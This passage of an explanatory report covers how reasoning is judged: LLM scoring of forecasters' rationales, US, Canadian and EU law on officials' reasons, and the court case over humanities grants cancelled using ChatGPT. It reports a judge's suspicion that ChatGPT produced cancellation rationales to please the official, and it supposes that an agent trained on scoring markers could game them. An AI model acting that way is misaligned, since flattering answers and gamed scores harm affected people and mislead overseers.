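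Comparing every pair of *n* arguments takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 choices, or 4,950 for a hundred arguments. Marcoci and colleagues reduced the number with a sorting procedure, which assumes that if raters prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. It needs about 2,000 choices for a hundred arguments, even with three raters on each comparison. With only one rater per comparison, mistakes badly distorted the order. Comparisons also only rank arguments, so the top-ranked argument may still be terrible. An auditor with a single loan file would first need a rival argument about the same loan, perhaps from a second AI agent.

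On one probability puzzle, the experts chose the argument behind the more accurate answer only 44% of the time. The puzzle describes two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in group B, 60% do. Someone drawn at random from all 200 has no licence, and the solver has to estimate the chance that they are in group A. Group A has 80 people without a licence and group B has 40, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%.

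One team reached 67% in a few lines of counting. Another wrote out Bayes' theorem in full notation but applied it to a person who *has* a licence, and got 25%. A reader who doesn't redo the calculation could easily prefer the second argument. Correct answers to this puzzle were also rare, and Marcoci and colleagues suggest this made it harder for experts to tell good arguments from bad.

The arguments in this example include the teams' answers, so a rater who solved the puzzle could choose the right answer without judging the reasoning. That would inflate the success rates. An auditor of a real decision usually can't work out the right answer independently.

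### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts remove this shortcut if people rate the reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. The largest test uses a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, and many added a written explanation, or rationale. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used 55,463 of these rationales on 368 yes-or-no questions. They kept only each person's first rationale on a question and dropped any under ten words. Half of the remaining rationales had 35 words or fewer, which is far shorter than an intelligence report or an AI agent's log.

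They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

$$BS = (f - o)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1. Some questions are harder than others, so Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the crowd, which they defined as the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people:

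$$BS_{\text{diff}} = BS_{\text{crowd}} - BS_{\text{forecaster}}$$

A positive difference means the forecaster beat the crowd. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a government will fall by December at 20%, while the crowd says 40%. If the government survives, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.2², or 0.04, and the crowd's is 0.4², or 0.16, so the difference is 0.12. If the government falls, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, and the difference is −0.28.

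Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, the crowd gives it a much higher one, and the true chance is 20%. The forecaster's judgment is perfect, but there is still a one in five chance that the event happens and the forecaster looks much worse than the crowd. Because of this luck, even a perfect measure of reasoning would have a limited correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues therefore also measured average accuracy over a season, where much of the luck cancels out, for forecasters with at least ten usable rationales.

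### Sixty markers and one score

Karvetski and colleagues wrote descriptions of sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call *Explanation Quality Markers*. They drew them from research on judgment, from the tournament's training material and from earlier studies of rationales. For most patterns they predicted in advance whether the pattern would accompany better or worse forecasts. These are five of them:

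| Marker | Pattern in the rationale | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Reasoning | uses past cases or data, for example to work out how often such events happen | positive |
| Timing | takes into account how long the event has left to occur | positive |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | the probability fits the argument and the doubts it expresses | positive |
| Confirmation Bias | offers evidence for a favoured outcome without looking for evidence of others | negative |
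| Extreme Confidence | treats the outcome as nearly certain | negative |

OpenAI's GPT-4o read each question, forecast and rationale, and scored every marker 0 for no evidence, 1 for some or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

Ten markers appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, so Karvetski and colleagues dropped them. One was a check on whether a source is credible, which is part of the first tradecraft standard in Directive 203. The tournament therefore provides no evidence on whether that habit helps. They combined the other fifty into a weighted sum:

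$$\text{composite score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{50}x_{50}$$

Each *x* is a rationale's score on one marker, and each *b* is that marker's weight. The weights were fitted with LASSO, a method that finds weights that predict accuracy well while penalizing their total size. A marker that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero. For single forecasts, 19 of the 50 markers had nonzero weights. Forecast and Rationale Align had the largest positive weight, and Extreme Confidence had the largest negative one.

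A formula fitted to known outcomes can match them by chance. To prevent this, Karvetski and colleagues divided the questions into five groups, set the formula's weights using four of them, and used those weights to score the fifth. They repeated this until they had scored every group. The composite therefore predicts accuracy from features of the reasoning and does not depend on anyone's overall opinion of the argument.

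### How well the scores predicted accuracy

The composite had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the average accuracy of forecasters. The correlations for older software, which mostly counts types of words, were 0.06 and 0.39. Of the 36 individual markers with a clear statistical link to forecasters' accuracy, 34 were linked in the expected direction.

GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of some of these events, which could have led it to give lower scores to forecasts that turned out wrong. Karvetski and colleagues therefore tested the composite on a later study, whose questions resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They kept the weights from the old tournament, although the new forecasters gave ranges for quantities instead of probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 and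 0.46.

The composite was better at finding weak forecasts than excellent ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament's forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, the lowest group trailed the crowd by an average of 0.13 Brier points and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy improved little above that. Forecasters showed a similar pattern, though their accuracy kept rising somewhat in the higher groups. Obvious faults, such as unsupported certainty, seem to be a better guide to accuracy than signs of excellence.

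Where a track record exists, it is more informative than the reasoning. Among forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the composite. Reading the reasoning is most useful when the decision-maker is new or when nobody will see the results of the decisions.

The instrument's scores also depend on how people use it. In a test on 500 rationales, when GPT-4o scored the markers one at a time instead of all together, only 59.6% of its scores stayed the same, and it found clear evidence in 497 rationales that the forecast did not fit the argument. An organisation that changes the instructions would have to check the scores against outcomes again.

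### Human ratings and the pull of length

In the tournament's final season, other forecasters rated some rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they applied a checklist of good forecasting habits. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the composite, using its weights from the earlier seasons, on 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. They made a similar comparison in the later study, where people rated how helpful each rationale was. The table shows correlations with accuracy.

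| Data | Measure of accuracy | Composite score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament | forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study | single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study | forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The tournament raters favored longer rationales. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of word count, although length had almost no correlation with forecast accuracy. In the later study, the correlation between ratings and length was 0.53. Raters also rewarded facts and concrete detail, which were associated with better forecasts. But they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest predictor of poor accuracy in a statistical model that included all the markers. Raters also disagreed considerably with each other, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters.

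In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues had already distinguished how useful readers found a comment from whether it improved their decisions. They describe length as a simple but strong baseline for predicting a comment's quality. Length can also be informative about accuracy. Among the Melbourne puzzles that both groups judged, longer arguments tended to support more accurate answers, with a correlation of 0.27. A reviewer cannot assume that a long explanation is either padded or thorough.

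This evidence does not establish that a language model judges reasoning better than people do. Karvetski and colleagues fitted the composite to past accuracy, but nobody showed the raters which features had gone with accurate forecasts. GPT-4o also saw each forecaster's probability. The tournament raters did not, so they could not check whether the probability fitted the argument, which was the marker with the largest positive weight. In the later study, the human ratings were slightly better for single forecasts, and the composite's lead for forecasters in the tournament could be due to chance. The case for the composite is strongest when it averages many rationales by the same person.

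### Screening with a correlation of 0.19

A correlation of 0.19 means that the composite accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts. Some of the rest is luck, so the composite is probably more closely linked to good judgment than to accuracy. The composite is still weak evidence about any one case. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two forecasts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. For two forecasters, with a correlation of 0.51, the figure would be about 67%.

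A weak signal can still help when there are many forecasts to review. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 forecasts and enough reviewers to reread 1,000. If it chooses them at random, about 500 will come from the less accurate half. If it chooses the 1,000 with the lowest scores, the same bell-curve calculation gives about 630. Each score costs less than one cent.

The other 370 or so forecasts are in the more accurate half. An organisation that overturned every low-scoring decision, or disciplined the people responsible, would be wrong in more than a third of these cases. A low score is a reason to review the file, but the reviewer then needs to find an actual fault, such as the insurance payout that the loan agent counted as wages.

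### Rationales written for other readers

The forecasters could not have tailored their rationales to GPT-4o's scoring, because the tournament ended in 2015, years before the model existed. They included statistical reasoning because they had thought about past cases, or at least wanted other people to believe they had. As with tradecraft scores, people who know what earns points can include it without thinking any better.

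Karvetski and colleagues found weak evidence of this in an experiment within the tournament. The organisers randomly assigned some new forecasters to a short course in probability. Those who took it wrote longer rationales and scored higher on Statistical Reasoning and four other markers that the course encouraged. But over three seasons, they were almost exactly as accurate as untrained newcomers. With only 413 people, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

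In the final season, the organisers judged one group of forecasters on its reasoning, as rated by people, and another on accuracy alone. According to *Appendix*, a supplement to the published experiment, the group judged on reasoning earned higher usefulness ratings but forecast less accurately. Its ratings were higher largely because its members wrote longer comments and reported using more of the concepts they had learned. Across all the groups, better-rated comments still tended to come from more accurate forecasters, so the ratings had some validity.

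An AI developer could create a much stronger incentive by training an agent to earn high marker scores. The agent might learn to mention past cases and express less confidence without changing its decisions. The developer could then no longer rely on the correlation of 0.19 and would have to measure it again on the trained agent's forecasts.

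## How US courts review an agency's reasons

Analysts' reports and forecasters' rationales are hard to score consistently. Judges who review US government agencies have a narrower task, because they decide only whether an agency's reasoning was good enough. They can reject a wise decision that the agency explained badly, or uphold one they would not have made themselves.

Judges get this power from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which requires them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court has interpreted those words in a series of cases. A judge establishes what material the agency had when it decided, identifies the reasons it gave at the time, and checks those reasons against the material. The APA covers federal agencies, not private lenders, so the car-loan applicant could not use it, but an auditor could follow the same steps.

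### The record and the reasons given at the time

In the late 1960s the Department of Transportation approved federal money for a six-lane motorway through Overton Park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary, John Volpe, never explained why there was none. When residents sued, government lawyers defended the choice with sworn statements that officials had written for the lawsuit.

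In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected those statements as a basis for review. It told the lower court to examine the full *administrative record*, the material that was before the Secretary when he decided. This rule stops an agency from strengthening its case later. It also stops opponents from using facts that nobody could have known at the time, which gives some protection against outcome bias.

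The Court also told the judge to ask whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and whether it had made a clear error of judgment, but not to replace the agency's judgment with the court's own. This is *deference*, accepting a defensible decision even if the reviewer would have decided differently. Volpe eventually declined to approve the route, and nobody built the motorway through the park.

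Under an older case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency itself gave. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It based its order on earlier court decisions about people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support it. The SEC's lawyers then argued that the commission's own experience justified the result. The Court would not consider that argument because the commission had not given that reason itself.

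The SEC reconsidered, relied on its experience this time, and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in 1947. The managers gained nothing from four more years of litigation, but Congress had entrusted the judgment to the commission, and the rule prevented its lawyers or the judges from making it for the commission. *Chenery* would also exclude an explanation that an agency asked a language model to write after someone had challenged the decision, however convincing it sounded.

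### State Farm's four grounds

The fullest statement of what counts as bad reasoning comes from a dispute about car safety. In 1977 the government ordered manufacturers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1982 models. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the requirement. The agency said it was no longer confident that the rule would save many lives, because manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in almost every car and drivers could easily detach them.

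In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to the choice it makes. Its reasoning is arbitrary if the agency:

1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
3. gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it;
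4. reached a conclusion so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

All nine justices faulted the agency for not discussing whether to require airbags, which it had itself found effective, if detachable automatic belts were the problem. Five justices also thought it had dismissed those belts too quickly, because a driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic one keeps working until somebody detaches it, so laziness would increase its use.

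The other four justices thought the agency had adequately explained its decision about seat belts. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for them, said that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for reappraising a programme's costs and benefits, as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress set.

Several of the intelligence agencies' tradecraft standards, including those on alternatives and on evidence for the other side, overlap with what courts check. If evaluators simply add up tradecraft ratings, strengths can offset a fatal weakness. In court, however, an agency that ignores an obvious alternative cannot make up for it with excellent data on everything else. Judges will uphold an explanation that is not entirely clear if they can follow the agency's reasoning, but they will not supply a missing reason.

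The split over seat belts also suggests the test may be unreliable, because nine experienced judges applied it to the same record and divided five to four. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions, and Republican appointees were more likely to uphold conservative ones. With the four grounds, a judge knows where to look for a fault but still has considerable room to decide whether a particular gap is important.

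### Why judges rarely question the official

The Supreme Court has discouraged judges from letting lawyers question senior officials about how they reached a decision. In a long dispute over the fees that traders charged at the Kansas City stockyards, the traders' lawyers questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length in court about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said that this should never have happened. Judges are not cross-examined about how they reached a verdict, and the Court thought senior officials deserved the same respect.

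The rule also has a practical advantage, because an official who testifies months later may remember better reasons than the ones that mattered at the time. Under *Overton Park*, a court may still question officials if they left no adequate explanation of the decision, or if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how strong the evidence may need to be. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office. His staff had looked for another department to request it, and the Justice Department asked for the question only after Ross's department approached it.

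The Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported adding the question. It still ruled against him, by five votes to four, because the reason he gave was contrived. The government then dropped the question.

Courts ordinarily assume that an agency's stated reason is its real one, and they question this only when the record gives them grounds for doubt. An auditor who applied this approach to an AI agent would have to decide whether the agent deserves the same initial trust, since the Court developed the assumption for public officials who are accountable for what they say.

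### The complaint about delay

Critics argue that this kind of review slows government down. An agency that expects a lawsuit may spend years answering every possible objection, or may decide not to act at all. Thomas McGarity (1992), a law professor, popularised the term "ossification" for this in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst (1990), in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, described how the agency in the seat-belt case had shifted from writing safety rules to recalling defective cars, which courts made much easier.

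Broader studies have found less of a problem. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, examined thousands of federal rules and found that procedural requirements did not seriously interfere with agencies' ability to act or, in most cases, to act on time. William Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, found that agencies were usually able to carry out their policies even after the federal appeals court in Washington had sent their rules back for better reasoning.

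These studies weaken the general complaint but don't refute it. A count of finished rules omits the rules that an agency never attempted, which worry critics most. Most of this research also concerns industry-wide regulations, which need far more explanation than a decision about one grant. Software can keep the record of an AI agent's decision with little effort, but people still need time to read it.

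### What ChatGPT did to the humanities grants

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other organisations learned that they had lost grants totalling over $100 million from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the government had acted unlawfully. Her opinion describes in unusual detail how officials used an AI system to justify cancelling the grants.

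President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, and neither had experience managing grants or judging work in the humanities.

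Fox focused on grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications or NEH's assessments of them.

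| Project | Related to DEI? | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Yes | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. |
| An edition of laws inscribed in classical Rome | Yes | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". |
| Digitising old radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | Yes | It shares "valuable cultural heritage". |
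| A history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes | Yes | The industry persuaded city officials to favour plastics. |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War | Yes | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises the contributions of Chinese American veterans. |
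| Discussions of war literature with veterans and others in West Texas | No | It "focuses on veterans". |

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him. Her opinion cites no test of this, and the West Texas answer shows that ChatGPT did not always say yes. The question's wording could explain many of the results, because a determined reader can relate almost any project about people or culture to diversity "at all".

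### Who checked the answers

Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word into the spreadsheets he used to choose grants for cancellation. He described them as an intermediary step, but neither he nor the government's lawyers could point to a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh "undertook any meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense".

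The lists then went to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He noticed that some contained no connection with DEI, and on 1 April he emailed Fox to ask that those projects continue, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. At his deposition, McDonald agreed that several rationales made no sense, including one describing a project to digitise historical flap books as a step towards inclusivity.

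McDonald's name appeared on the cancellation letters, but DOGE staff had drafted them, typed in his signature and sent them. One version told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities, that they had materially failed to comply with the grant terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or make any finding about the individual project. Recipients would not have known that ChatGPT had produced a rationale, so they could not have contested it.

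The court nearly missed it too, because the 27 documents the government first produced as the administrative record didn't mention ChatGPT, the keyword searches or the criteria for choosing grants. In *Order*, issued in December 2025, McMahon (2025) called this record "far from complete" and told the government to search the files of everyone involved and make four officials available for questioning. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. McMahon cited *Department of Commerce* to justify going beyond the original record, because reviewing an incomplete or contrived explanation is an empty ritual.

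Some evidence may have been lost, because the officials had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. McMahon declined to impose sanctions because the grantees could win without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court. ChatGPT's part in the decision was easier to reconstruct than the officials'. The spreadsheets preserved each description beside ChatGPT's answer, so lawyers could compare the two, but they had to question Fox and Cavanaugh under oath to learn what they had done with the answers.

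### Speech, equality and authority

McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds, and none of them was poor reasoning:

- **Free speech.** The First Amendment forbids the government to withdraw funding from private expression because it dislikes the viewpoint. NEH pays for scholars' own work, and DOGE cancelled grants because it associated them with DEI or with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** The Fifth Amendment restricts the government's power to classify people by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. Fox had searched for terms such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay", and hundreds of ChatGPT's rationales relied solely on a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait.
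- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave power over NEH's grants to its chairperson. It gave DOGE none, yet DOGE decided which grants to end.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the results, so the classifications were the government's own. The lack of meaningful review supported her conclusion because it helped to show that no independent judgment separated ChatGPT's output from the government's action.

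McMahon ridiculed the rationale for the Dutch house, but she held that the free-speech claim did not depend on whether DOGE's labels were coherent, because DOGE had used them to eliminate ideas it disliked. The government would have been in the same position if a more careful model had correctly identified every project about race, or if a human had thoroughly checked the labels using the same criterion.

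McMahon came closest to judging the government's logic when she considered equal protection. The government said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste. She replied that a project's connection with a race or religion measures neither merit nor waste, so the cancellations would fail even the most lenient constitutional test, which requires only a rational link between a classification and a legitimate aim.

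The grantees had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the APA, but McMahon did not decide that claim. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 generally belong in a specialised court. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had indicated that some APA challenges to cancelled grants may belong there too. One group of grantees conceded that these orders appeared to block its APA claims, and winning those claims would have brought no additional remedy. McMahon left the question until the Supreme Court settles it.

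In a preliminary ruling the previous July, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) had found the grantees likely to succeed under the APA as well. But that finding depended on the free-speech violation, and the court did not yet know about the use of ChatGPT.

### What State Farm would have asked

If McMahon had reached the APA claim, the court would have applied *State Farm*'s four grounds to the same evidence, starting with whether DOGE relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Congress told NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE treated those subjects as reasons to cancel grants. This would probably have been the grantees' strongest argument.

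DOGE also left out important aspects of the problem. It did not consider the scholarly value of the projects or check whether each recipient had complied with the grant terms. There is no sign that it weighed the harm to people who had rearranged their lives because of the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job.

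The explanations also ran counter to the evidence. The letter accused recipients of breaking the terms of their grants, but DOGE had not found that any of them had done so. The descriptions ChatGPT received did not support several of its rationales. The plastics project concerned industrial policy and city regulations, and ChatGPT's reason did not connect it with diversity, equity or inclusion.

Some results were also too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. ChatGPT labelled a project on Chinese American veterans as related to DEI on the grounds that it recognised their contributions, and labelled one for West Texas as unrelated on the grounds that it was about veterans. The people making these distinctions were not specialists, who sometimes see differences that a judge would miss, and NEH's own staff had rated the grants "not applicable".

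The government could have replied that a new administration may change its priorities, as Rehnquist wrote, and that a federal regulation lets an agency, to the extent the law allows, end a grant that no longer serves those priorities. Some rationales, such as the one for the Colfax documentary, described their projects accurately. If NEH's chairman had read the files and explained a lawful change of policy, a court might have upheld some cancellations. But because nobody separated the sound rationales from the absurd ones, a court would probably have rejected the whole batch.

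Even a victory under *State Farm* might have given the grantees less protection. A court that finds an agency's reasoning inadequate normally sends the decision back, and the agency may then reach the same result with better reasons, as the SEC did after *Chenery*. McMahon permanently barred the government from ending these grants on the same or similar grounds, even if it argues for them better. NEH can still act against an individual grant for a lawful reason.

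### The appeal and the state councils' case

The government appealed to the federal appeals court in New York on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a running history of the case. The appeal was still open in late August. The scholarly associations that brought one of the two lawsuits have their own appeal over NEH's closed offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

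A parallel case in Oregon does concern the quality of the government's reasoning. NEH also funds state humanities councils, and it cancelled their grants in the same period. A federal judge temporarily blocked these cancellations in an *Opinion and Order* (2025). In April 2026 the councils asked for a final judgment, arguing in their *Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious and that the court should consider evidence from outside the record the government chose to submit.

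The councils also have to show that they are in the right court, a question that has divided judges in many disputes over cancelled grants. Guillén (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* that in August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the administration's mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay the money out. If courts treat such cancellations as contract disputes, grantees may have no court that will review the government's reasons under *State Farm*, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

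## Reasons owed to the person affected in Canada and Europe

The scholars who lost their humanities grants learned what ChatGPT had written about their projects only through a lawsuit. Canadian and European law treats reasons partly as something an authority owes the person affected, so that they can understand the decision and judge whether to challenge it. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the evidence supported the result and whether anybody answered the person's arguments. A language model can now write such an answer in seconds, and lawyers disagree about whether it should count.

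### Vavilov and the right to an answer

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies who were living there under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but the law makes an exception for the children of diplomats and of other representatives or employees of a foreign government. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship decided that the exception covered the children of undercover agents, and cancelled his citizenship certificate. Vavilov had argued that it applied only to children whose parents had diplomatic privileges, which his parents never had. The Registrar's reasons did not address that argument or the part of the statute that supported it. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in his favour, and he remained a citizen.

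The Court used the case to explain how judges should review most official decisions. A judge starts from the reasons the decision-maker gave and asks whether they make the decision *reasonable*, without first working out what the right decision would have been. To pass, the reasons must:

- be internally coherent, without circular arguments or missing steps;
- fit the facts and the law that apply to the case;
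- respond to the person's main arguments, though not to every point;
- be fuller when more is at stake, for example when someone could lose a livelihood or the right to stay in the country.

US courts also check an agency's logic and evidence under *State Farm*, but the duty to respond gives an auditor of individual decisions something more specific to look for. Suppose the car-loan applicant had attached a letter explaining that the $2,700 was an insurance payout. A reviewer applying the *Vavilov* test would find the letter in the decision record and check how the agent had weighed it. If the agent had opened the letter and ignored it, its reasons would probably fail the test, even if they dealt well with everything else.

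### The Chalk River permit

Canadian Nuclear Laboratories wanted to build a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, Ontario. The work would destroy habitat used by protected species, so the company needed a permit from the environment minister. The minister could grant one only if satisfied that the company had considered "all reasonable alternatives" and adopted the best solution. The minister granted the permit, and the Kebaowek First Nation and several environmental groups sued.

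The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Back to 'Reasons First'* (2026) explains that two courts rejected the permit for different reasons. The Federal Court thought the minister had misread the law. For instance, it saw no good explanation of why the search for alternatives had covered only land that a state-owned nuclear company already held. The Federal Court of Appeal said that the minister, not a judge, should first decide what "reasonable alternatives" means. It still ruled against the permit because nothing in the decision letter, the permit or an internal memo showed how the minister had interpreted those words.

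After the decision, a civil servant swore an affidavit to help defend it. The appeal judges refused to rely on the affidavit, because doing so would let an authority write new reasons once it knew what it had to defend. They could imagine a defensible case for the site, but wrote that "it is not the court's job to craft coherent reasons". The case went back to the minister for a new decision, according to Persaud's *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*.

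The result resembles the *Chenery* rule in the United States. The law did not require the minister to write formal reasons, but the file still had to contain a line of reasoning that a court could follow. An AI agent's logs might contain one. If they don't, an authority in Canada could hardly fill the gap by asking the agent for an explanation after someone has sued.

### European duties to explain

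The EU's treaties require its institutions to give reasons for their legal acts, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of the right to good administration. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) quotes a Court of Justice test that requires the statement of reasons to "disclose in a clear and unequivocal fashion the reasoning followed ...". The Court treats inadequate reasons as a fault in themselves, so an institution can lose a case even if its decision was lawful in substance.

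Private companies have a narrower duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A person who faces an automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice held that this entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to the customer's data.

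Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the computation would satisfy this duty, because the customer could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

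An auditor could check this kind of explanation by rerunning the credit model with, say, a higher income. But even if the customer learns that a different address would have changed the score, they might still not know why an address should matter. *Record Sufficiency* summarises work by the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who draws this distinction between explaining *how* an authority reached a decision and giving the reasons *why* it did so.

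Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation that used an AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies when a human makes the final decision with the system's help.

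The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a car-loan applicant in the EU could use Article 86 where no other EU law already gives the same right. Under the Act's timetable, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, but those are in a different chapter from Article 86.

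### One refused licence

Lawyers from different countries have applied their own legal rules to the same hypothetical case. Ms Tramp wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion on her application, and the local authority refuses the licence as "contrary to the public interest". It gives no other reason and will not let her see the program. She goes to court, and during the trial the authority offers reasons written by a person. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, analyse the case under Austrian and Chinese law, and other contributors cover nine more legal systems.

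Most of them think the original refusal lacks adequate reasons. They disagree about whether the authority can repair it.

| Legal system | Human reasons offered at the trial | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | cannot replace reasons that the original decision should have contained | the court decides the application itself |
| China | inadmissible | the court could annul the refusal, and she can ask for a new decision that involves a human |
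| European Union | probably too late | the court would probably annul the refusal |
| Italy | an explanatory note may be acceptable | the court could still annul, especially if the note gives different reasons from the original ones |
| Netherlands | the court may let the authority add them | the court annuls the refusal but can leave its effects in place |
| United Kingdom | normally allowed only to clarify reasons already given | uncertain; a court might accept an account of how the program weighed the factors |
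| United States | not allowed | she might get a general explanation of the program, more likely if the government built it |

In the Netherlands, Ms Tramp could win her case and still not get a licence. In Estonia, the authority might be able to show that no human reasoning was needed because the AI had considered everything relevant, but no Estonian court has yet decided such a case. In France, she could ask which data and parameters the program used and how much weight it gave each in her case.

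The German contributors examine the cause of the refusal most closely. German law does not allow an authority to fully automate a discretionary decision, so they also consider what would happen under a looser law. The authority could then add missing reasons later, but only those that had actually led to the refusal, so it would have to investigate why the program had decided as it did. If the program was too opaque for that, the court would forbid the authority to use it for the new decision.

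The contributors also disagree about source code. Italian courts have held that people affected by a program may see its code. The German contributors doubt that this would help much, because neither Ms Tramp nor the judge could find the reasons for the decision about her in the code of a system trained on large amounts of data.

### Whether a model may write the reasons

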